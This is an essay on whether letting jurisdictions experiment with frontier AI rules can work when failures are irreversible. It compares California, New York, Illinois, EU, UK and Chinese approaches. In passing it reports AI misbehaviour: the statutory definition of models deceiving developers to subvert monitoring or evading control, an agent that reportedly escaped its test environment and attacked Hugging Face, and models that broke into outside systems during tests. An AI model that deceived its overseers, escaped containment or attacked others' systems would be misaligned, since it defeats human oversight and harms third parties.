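# Testing AI rules in different jurisdictions when some AI failures cannot be undone

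## The laboratories-of-democracy argument and the five conditions it needs

In a federation such as the United States, each state can pass its own laws on many subjects. A familiar defence of this arrangement is that it helps the whole country learn, because one state can try a new law and the others can copy it if it works or avoid it if it fails. Americans who argue this way call the states "laboratories of democracy". The reasoning applies equally to countries and to unions of countries such as the European Union. All of these are jurisdictions, meaning states, countries or unions of countries with the power to make binding rules.

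Lawmakers now use the same argument about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a small number of companies build. Several US states, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China regulate these models differently, and one argument for allowing this is that the differences will show which rules work. That reasoning depends on mistakes being small enough to correct. Many AI researchers and some developers take seriously the possibility that a frontier model could cause irreparable harm. Whether the argument survives that possibility depends on the conditions it originally required, which the court case behind the phrase helps identify.

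### The Oklahoma ice law

In 1925 the Oklahoma legislature declared the making and selling of ice a public business. Anyone who wanted to enter it had to show the state's Corporation Commission at a hearing that the town needed another supplier, and the Commission could refuse a licence if existing plants already met demand. The New State Ice Company held a licence and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City. When a man named Liebmann bought a plot there and began to build an ice plant without a licence, the company sued to stop him. It lost in two lower courts and then in the U.S. Supreme Court, in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932).

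Justice George Sutherland, writing for the majority, saw no difference between an ice seller and a grocer or a dairyman. He reasoned that the law kept newcomers out and so protected existing firms against the public. He also rejected the idea that a state could save such a law by calling it an experiment, because the Constitution protects some liberties that no state may suspend to test a policy.

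Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, joined by Justice Harlan Stone. Writing during the Depression, Brandeis had no great faith in economic planning. "Man is weak and his judgment is at best fallible," he wrote, and he admitted that the remedy might prove worse than the disease. He took this fallibility as a reason to permit trials, since people had also thought flying impossible until somebody flew. In the passage that made the case famous, he wrote that a "single courageous State" could serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country".

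The phrase "laboratories of democracy" does not appear in Brandeis's dissent. Golden and Levinson, in *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law* (2024), point out that later writers coined it, and that Brandeis objected more to judges striking down economic laws, including federal ones, than to the federal government. He eventually won that argument. The Court never overruled the ice decision, but later rulings recognising broad legislative power have in effect replaced it, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*.

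Brandeis's clause about risk matters more here than his slogan. As Golden and Levinson observe, he did not make clear whether he meant it as a limit on the experiments he was defending or as an assumption about how experiments turn out. The argument is strong if the clause is a limit, because outsiders have little reason to stop Oklahomans from choosing a bad ice law that harms only Oklahomans. If the clause is an assumption, it is false whenever a law's effects cross the border. The argument therefore holds only under a condition, and it is fair to ask what other conditions it needs.

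### What has to be true for a trial to pay off

If one state's new rule leaves another state better off, several things must have happened in between.

For variation, the two states must have had different rules, or there would have been nothing to compare. For observation, somebody must have been able to see the results reasonably soon and tell the effect of the rule from everything else that was going on. The ice case shows how hard this can be. The company's lawyers told the Court that the ice trade had improved noticeably since 1925 and credited the act, while Liebmann's lawyers replied that the firms could have made the same improvements without it. A comparison with a similar state that had no such law would have helped.

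Transfer then requires the other state to have acted on what it saw, in circumstances similar enough for the lesson to apply. Copying is easily mistaken for transfer. Arkansas legislators passed an ice law like Oklahoma's in 1929, and legislators in Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, New York and Texas introduced bills, though nobody had settled whether Oklahoma's law did any good.

Containment requires that the harm from a bad rule stay with the people who chose it, a condition Brandeis stated himself. Reversibility requires that the first state be able to correct its mistake. Brandeis relied on this too, though few people quote him for it. He was willing to accept a local ice monopoly because the Commission kept the power to end it whenever the public interest required.

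Variation, observation and transfer determine how much states can learn from a trial, while containment and reversibility determine how much harm it can do. If states learn nothing, they waste some effort, but if the harm can be neither contained nor reversed, a single trial can be ruinous even when everyone learns from it.

### A case where the conditions roughly hold

Graduated driver licensing is an ordinary policy that fits the argument about as well as anything does. Under these laws, teenagers first drive under supervision, then alone with limits, typically on night driving or on carrying young passengers, before getting a full licence. Florida passed the first full version in 1996.

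The states acted at different times and set different requirements, and they could see the results. The Los Angeles Times' *License Laws Cut Teen Driver Deaths* reported that the casualty rate among Florida drivers aged 15 to 17 fell 9% in 1997, the law's first full year. The night-time crash rate fell 17% and the daytime rate 7%, as one would expect from a law that restricts driving at night. Researchers could compare Florida with Alabama, the state next door, which had no such law. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, later cited falls in crashes involving 16-year-olds of 26% in Michigan and 25% in North Carolina.

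Four more states followed in 1996, eight in 1997, 12 in 1998 and 11 in 1999, according to The Northerner's *Tougher drivers licensing saves lives* (2005). The first dozen acted before anyone could have had a full year of Florida data, so their decisions rested partly on enthusiasm and partly on older evidence about parts of the scheme. By 2006 every state had at least one of the main elements, according to *History and current status of state graduated driver licensing (GDL) laws* (Williams, McCartt and Sims, 2016).

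Containment held well enough, since teenagers do most of their driving near home. Reversibility held too, as all but seven states upgraded their original laws at least once, and Williams and colleagues counted 158 times that a state added or strengthened a main element. Later studies also found a possible side effect. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure*, a study of people aged 18 to 20, cites research that links strong programmes to higher fatal crash rates among 18-year-olds, perhaps because some teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the restrictions. A state that finds this convincing can extend its rules to older beginners.

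Reversibility here means only that the harm from a state's mistake did not spread and that the state could still change its policy. Every road death is permanent, and a state that waited three years to pass a good law had more deaths because of the delay. But it could still pass the law in the fourth year and protect drivers from then on.

### Whether states behave like laboratories

Many legal scholars doubt that states work this way even for ordinary policy. Tyler and Gerken (2021) begin *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* with the obstacles to state experiments. State officials have tiny budgets, short legislative sessions and little expertise. Voters may punish politicians more for a failed experiment than they reward them for a successful one, and a state that waits can copy a success at a fraction of the cost. Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1980 that this free riding, together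 with re-election pressure, would lead state and local governments to run few useful experiments. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, also give risk aversion and free riding as reasons to doubt state-led experiments.

States nevertheless pass many new laws. Tyler and Gerken explain this by arguing that interest groups, activists and funders do most of the inventing. After the 2016 elections, Republicans took full control of Iowa's government for the first time in nearly two decades and rewrote the rules for public-sector unions. The bill drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative-leaning group. An affiliate of a national network of think tanks published briefs supporting it, and the Iowa chapter of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, pressed legislators to commit themselves publicly. Groups like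 these push a bill wherever they have political leverage, which may not be where a trial would be most informative, and they have little reason to drop the bill if the results disappoint.

Golden and Levinson add problems of experimental design. States seldom assign policies at random. If states differ enough to justify a federal system, one state's results may not apply in another. A policy's effects can also spread across state lines. When Colorado legalised the sale of marijuana, people from neighbouring states could buy it there and drive home. Nebraska and Oklahoma tried to sue Colorado in the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case.

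Defenders of the idea have answers, some better than others. ALEC's *Closing the laboratories just as they are most needed* describes how an effective policy can spread to other states or become federal policy, and complains that progressives have lost Brandeis's way of thinking. But ALEC has its own bills to spread, and its account of transfer working as it should does little to answer the charge that adoption often has nothing to do with results. Gerken herself defends spillovers in *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, where she and Dawson call them an essential part of democracy. That seems right for their example of Vermont's food-labelling law, where the burden on outsiders is a new label, but it is much harder to defend when outsiders cannot recover from the harm.

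The Florida driving law is a better reply to the critics than either. The Northerner reported that Governor Lawton Chiles's mail ran 15 to 1 against it. Legislators passed it by voice vote at 1:52 a.m., eight minutes before the session ended, in a bundle of last-minute bills that honoured a retiring senator. Although nobody designed the law as an experiment, other states could learn from it because crashes are frequent and the authorities were already counting them. The critics may therefore be right about how laws get made but wrong that nothing useful comes of them. At a minimum, a trial needs an outcome frequent enough to measure and a level of harm that the trial state can absorb.

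### What is different about frontier AI

A frontier AI model is a program that a developer trains on enormous amounts of text, computer code and other data until it can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Few organisations can afford to train frontier AI models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and 10^26 is a hundred million billion billion. Training at that scale takes warehouses full of specialised chips and the electricity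 to run them for weeks or months. So only a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Training a model costs far more than serving each additional customer, so a developer trains once and sells everywhere. It copies the weights to data centres and gives customers access over the internet, so a school in Utah and a bank in Belgium may be using the same model. The developer can add filters for one country or keep a product out of another, but it does not train a separate model for each jurisdiction. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies.

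Each of the fifty states had its own population of teenage drivers, but the states all share the same few AI models. If one state's rules are too weak to prevent a failure in one of those models, the failure is unlikely to affect only that state. There are also far fewer developers to compare than there were teenage drivers.

### Trying a rule and trying a system

People who talk about experimenting with AI often treat two different activities as one. In a rule trial, legislators in one jurisdiction adopt a rule in a way that lets others see and use the results. In a system trial, a developer sells a new model or runs it inside the company without knowing everything it will do. The two kinds of trial go wrong in different ways.

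Suppose a state requires developers to run a set of safety tests before release, and the tests turn out to be useless. Companies have wasted money and customers have waited for products. The legislature can repeal the requirement, though a firm that now makes its money from testing will lobby to keep it. Customers can't recover the benefits they missed while waiting, but the state can usually get back to roughly where it started.

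Now suppose the state has no such requirement, and a company releases a model that good tests would have caught. If the result is a week of broken hospital computers, the harm is severe but people recover from it. If the model helps someone start a pandemic, the legislature can pass a strict law a month later, but the law won't bring back the people who died. Being able to change the rule later doesn't help with an irreversible failure, which is a harm that nobody can undo with any effort society could sustain.

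This difference is easy to miss in the ordinary examples. Ice plants were well understood, so Oklahoma's trial tested only a rule. Teenage driving was risky, but each crash added little to the total harm, and the total changed slowly enough for legislators to respond. A legislature that waits for evidence on frontier AI has adopted a permissive rule, and the evidence comes from trials of AI systems that other people are running. Repealing a strict rule may take as many votes as tightening a lax one, but only the tightening can come too late to prevent an irreversible failure.

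On 1 December 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah legislature, argued at a panel in Washington against preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. He said state AI laws "are laboratories of democracy" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States could test approaches, he said, and give federal lawmakers examples to build on. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, described the next step, in which Congress would find the strongest state protections and match them.

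Fiefia wanted states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and he left catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The National Governors Association took a similar position on 22 November, when it asked Congress to let states govern how people use AI while Washington oversees risks of national and international scope, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Both positions in effect concede Brandeis's condition that a state's experiment not put the rest of the country at risk, since even politicians who like the laboratory argument do not rely on it for harms that would spread beyond one state.

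Fiefia's own bill does not fit clearly on either side of that line. It would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the authorities, and would bar them from punishing whistleblowers. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back. The rule would be easy to undo, since Utah could stop requiring the reports if they proved worthless. Other states would also benefit. Anyone in Ohio could read a protocol published to satisfy Utah, which gives Ohio a reason to let Utah go first. But the models that those protocols describe will be on sale in both states whether or not the bill passes.

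## The frontier AI laws of the US states

Fiefia's bill resembles laws that three larger states already have. California enacted the first in September 2025. New York's governor signed another that December and a heavily revised version in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three laws mainly require developers to disclose information, whereas an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have kept some models from reaching the public.

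### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which both houses of the California Legislature passed in August. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train, along with models made by extensively retraining one of those. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that included tests for "critical harm". The main examples of critical harm were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

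The strictest provision barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it inside the company for anything beyond training and testing, if this carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, could have asked a court to enforce the ban. A provision like this lets a state stop a dangerous trial of an AI system before it starts, while under a disclosure law the trial goes ahead and the developer has to describe it. "Unreasonable" is vague, and the bill left much of its meaning to the courts. A judge could have considered, among other things, whether the developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models.

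Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, even if nobody had been hurt. A safety incident was any event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm because a model acted on its own without a user's request, somebody stole or leaked the weights, important safety controls failed, or somebody misused the model to cause critical harm.

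If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the developer faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and then $30 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts to propose something else. Their final report came out in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put its recommendations into law. In an analysis that September, California State Assembly committee staff called SB 53 much narrower than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch".

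### SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

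Any frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a short report covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report serious incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Most of the other duties apply only to large developers. They must publish a safety framework, a document describing how they find, measure and limit severe risks from their models. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment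 of risks from internal use.

Each developer chooses the danger thresholds and safeguards in its framework, and the Attorney General can sue it for failing to follow them. This gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. The law limits that incentive by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a promise gets weaker.

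Two definitions determine when the law's most urgent duty applies. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 then counts four things as a "critical safety incident":

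1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights, where this "results in death or bodily injury". (Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the company's systems.)
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", as defined above.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. Cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" placed on it. This counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

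The first three items require that harm has already happened. Only the fourth can cover a near miss (an incident that could have caused severe harm but did not), and only if the model deceived its developer. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them, SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours, provided the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 does not require a report until somebody is injured, and by then the state can do little about the stolen copy. SB 53 also has a slightly wider definition that counts property damage from stolen weights, but that definition helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection and does not affect what companies must report.

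A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

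The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. Penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a well-funded new company with little revenue could train a model above the threshold, fail to report an incident, and owe nothing under this part of the law. The California legislature also barred the state's cities and counties from writing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so they cannot test alternatives.

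### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The original version was closer to SB 1047. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, it would have barred a developer from releasing a model it judged to carry an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original penalties as up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

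Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the amended law as closer to California's and possibly easier for companies that operate in several states. The amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

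The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the earlier ban on release and uses California's two thresholds. Its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match California's almost word for word. Safety frameworks must cover the same ten topics, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. It is not yet clear whether this will make the frameworks longer.

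Incident reporting is stricter in New York than in California, with a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, but New York's starts as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so it can start before an internal investigation reaches a conclusion. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

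New York also set up an office to receive the reports, inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must share its running costs and file a statement every two years listing their main owners and contacts. Those that don't file face a penalty of $1,000 a day. More importantly, the office can write regulations and consider new reporting requirements, such as information on what happened after an incident. California's legislature gave the Office of Emergency Services no such general power.

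For other violations, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, a tenth of the amounts in the original bill. These penalties apply only to large developers, as in California. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, unlike California's law.

### Illinois and the first mandatory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that it goes significantly further than the California and New York laws because it requires annual independent audits. It uses the same thresholds and definition of a critical safety incident as those laws, and it adopts New York's penalties and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, as California does, and requires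 an annual filing and a fee. The filing duty starts in January 2027, and the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start in January 2028.

Auditors and developers must not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor's fee, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must employ or contract with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and the developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that auditors read this material on company premises and take no copies.

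At the end, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, describes any material departures from them, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Because incident reports stay confidential, the audits may become the public's best independent source on whether these companies do what they promise.

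An auditor can find that a company followed its safety framework perfectly even if the framework is inadequate. The act doesn't require the auditor to test the model or to decide whether it is safe to release. This is a serious limit, but checking compliance is still useful because many of the relevant facts are visible only from inside a company. An outsider can read a company's promise to test every model before using it internally but can't tell whether the company ran the tests.

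### California's two laws on auditors

California nearly required audits first. According to California State Assembly committee staff, a 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, giving the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. It only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to what extent those assessors took part in evaluating each model.

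On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on the auditors themselves. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety. CIO Dive reported that the law sets out how these bodies can check AI models for compliance with state law. California State Assembly committee staff had called them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. An Illinois auditor checks a company against the act and the company's own framework, while a verification organisation could find that a compliant company is still doing too little or is doing more than the law requires. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, calls the framework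 the first of its kind in the nation. The law may start to operate in January 2027, which GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 813* (2026) gives as the usual date for California bills signed this year.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) analyzed an April 2025 draft, under which auditors would enroll with a state agency and any AI audit required by state law would have to meet minimum standards. SB 53 requires no audits, so California will have a registry but does not yet require frontier developers to be audited. Illinois will require audits from 2028 but has no equivalent list of approved auditors. If California's registry works, Illinois developers could hire auditors from it.

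### The bills that stalled

Fiefia's bill in Utah, HB 286, would have created a similar law in a Republican-controlled state. In February 2026 the White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate. California's law had then been in force for less than two months, so the objection, right or wrong, could not have been based on evidence of how such a law works in practice. Frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have also stalled. Each would have added another state to compare, though the comparison would show less if the states used the same definitions and regulated the same few companies.

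### How much the laws differ

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
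| Ban on risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reportable incident | Higher risk of critical harm is enough | Actual harm, or deception by the model that raises catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
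| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Who sues | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Levi and colleagues see an emerging "patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three enacted laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. The Daily Herald reported that the Illinois law was similar in most ways to the other two. The texts mostly support the second view. Legislators in different states chose the same words for the thresholds, the definition of an incident and the contents of a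 safety framework, though they may have done so more by copying than by learning from one another.

Where the states' provisions are identical, comparing them can't show whether another version would work better. If dangerous models come to need less computing than the threshold of 10^26 operations, all three states will miss the same models. If the definition of an incident is too narrow, no state will have a broader one that reveals what the others miss. The laws may differ more later, because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the thresholds every year, starting in January 2027, and New York's office can propose changes too.

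The penalties differ, but probably by too little to change any developer's behaviour, and any change would be hard to detect. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest these penalties apply to, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue and a $3 million fine is 0.6%. The largest developers earn far more, so the fines would be an even smaller share of their revenue.

The reporting deadlines are quite different, at 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but from January 2027 California will find it hard to learn how a 15-day rule works on its own. A developer that sells a model in both states must meet the shorter deadline for the same incident, and by then it has done most of the work for the longer one. If companies file separately in each state, officials could still compare what a developer knew after three days with what it knew after fifteen. That might show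 whether the faster deadline produces useful warnings or mostly blank forms. Since the reports are confidential, officials would have to share them or publish the comparison, and the laws allow sharing but don't require it.

The choice of agency may be a more useful difference, although the legislators don't seem to have intended it as a test. California and Illinois send incident reports to bodies that deal with disasters, while New York sends them to a financial regulator with experience supervising large firms. An emergency agency might respond faster, and a financial regulator might ask better questions about a company's internal controls. Testing this would require evidence of how each agency handled a real incident, and there may be very few incidents.

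The Illinois audits are the most promising of the differences. Auditors will see inside the companies, and officials in any state can use the redacted reports, which will be public. If auditors find that companies departed from their safety frameworks without disclosing it under California's law, that would be good evidence that disclosure without audits is not enough. If they find no such departures, the result will be harder to interpret, because the companies may be complying or the auditors may be missing violations. There will also be no unaudited group for comparison, because the large developers audited in Illinois also sell in California and New York. The best available comparison will be between what each company disclosed before 2028 and what its auditor finds afterwards.

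The enacted laws in all three states leave the decision to release a model to the company that built it, even when the release is dangerous. Legislators in both California and New York voted to ban releases that pose an unreasonable risk, but neither ban became law after reaching the governor. Such a ban could prevent a harm that no later law could repair. It could also block useful models, or prove unworkable, since nobody has shown that a court or an agency can reliably tell an unreasonable risk from a reasonable one before a model is in use. Because none of the three states has a ban in force, their laws will not produce evidence about which of these effects it would have.

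## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and China regulate frontier AI

The American state laws leave the decision to release a model to its developer. The European Union has given a regulator the power to take a model off the market. British officials test many of the same models before release but cannot stop a launch, because Parliament has never passed a law on frontier AI. In China, a company needs government approval to offer a chatbot to the public, although officials mainly check its answers for forbidden content.

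The rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China differ far more than those in California, New York and Illinois, so there is more to compare. How much anyone can learn from the comparison depends on what each government finds out and how much of it becomes public.

### The European Union's duties and code

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for products that use AI and another for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

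The act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm, for example to public health or safety, from the most capable models. It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold, whereas the three American states would have to change their laws or regulations to do so. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that no US state law yet covers as many models, or as many kinds of risk and harm, as the EU's rules.

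Developers of these models must test them, including through organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse them. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines and buildings that host them. Publishing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

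The act states these duties in a few lines, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that fills in the detail. The Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer first writes a safety framework. For each model, it then examines at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model, compares the results with limits it set in advance, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It explains the decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If the risk is not acceptable, the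 developer has promised not to go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

That promise resembles the ban on risky releases in California's vetoed SB 1047, except that each developer sets its own limits. The Code also normally requires developers to use independent evaluators. A developer can go without them if it has shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find anyone qualified. The act does not require outside evaluation, which CSIS describes as controversial in both Europe and the United States.

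The Code also sets deadlines for a first report after a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure,
- five days for a serious security breach, including the copying of model weights,
- ten days for a death,
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

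The five-day rule covers the stolen-weights case that California's SB 53 misses, because it applies whether or not anybody has been hurt.

### What the Commission can do

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the largest fine that New York or Illinois can seek for a single violation. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

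On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised recalls in public in connection with particular incidents. In this case, an agent running on two OpenAI models had left its test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

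A recall would work well for a model that customers use over the internet, because the developer could cut off European access within hours. It would do little about weights that people had already downloaded. It also would not stop the developer from selling the model elsewhere, though some companies may apply European standards worldwide because one set of procedures is cheaper than two.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legislators changed the timetable before any company had to comply with them, so they relied on forecasts of the cost rather than results. The delay did not affect the duties on frontier models.

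### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new investigatory powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of letters. In one, the office asked some of the developers of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Mondaq dates the letters to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is probably closer to the letters because he is a lawyer who represents model developers. The dates may differ because the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, publicised the letters on the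 weekend of the 29th.

Lawyers also describe the letters' legal force differently. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under some other parts of the act, a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Mondaq nevertheless calls such requests legally binding, and the act does let the Commission fine a developer that ignores a request about a general-purpose model. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model.

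By October the Commission had written to companies, including Chinese firms, and was reviewing replies. It had a panel of 60 scientific experts to advise it and was building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It had also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These steps do not show that any developer broke the rules.

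The EU's rules are designed mainly to prevent a developer from releasing a dangerous model because nobody else could object. The opposite risk is that Europeans wait longer for useful models, or never get them, because a developer finds the paperwork or legal exposure too burdensome. The Commission can correct that mistake by lifting a restriction more easily than it can reverse a mistaken approval. For now, it relies heavily on documents that developers write about themselves.

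Outsiders can read much less than the Commission. The training-data summaries are public, but under the Code, developers are expected to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission has not named the companies that received its first letters. Regnier called these "simple requests" and said that talks with all the companies were continuing. Companies may answer more frankly in confidence, but officials in California or the United Kingdom can then learn from the exercise only if the Commission shares the results.

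### Regulatory sandboxes and review clauses

The AI Act has two features meant for learning, and the better known is the regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a company tries a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, usually with few customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularised the idea when it opened a sandbox for financial firms in 2016. It accepted 50 of 146 applicants in the first two rounds, and 41 of those 50 ran tests.

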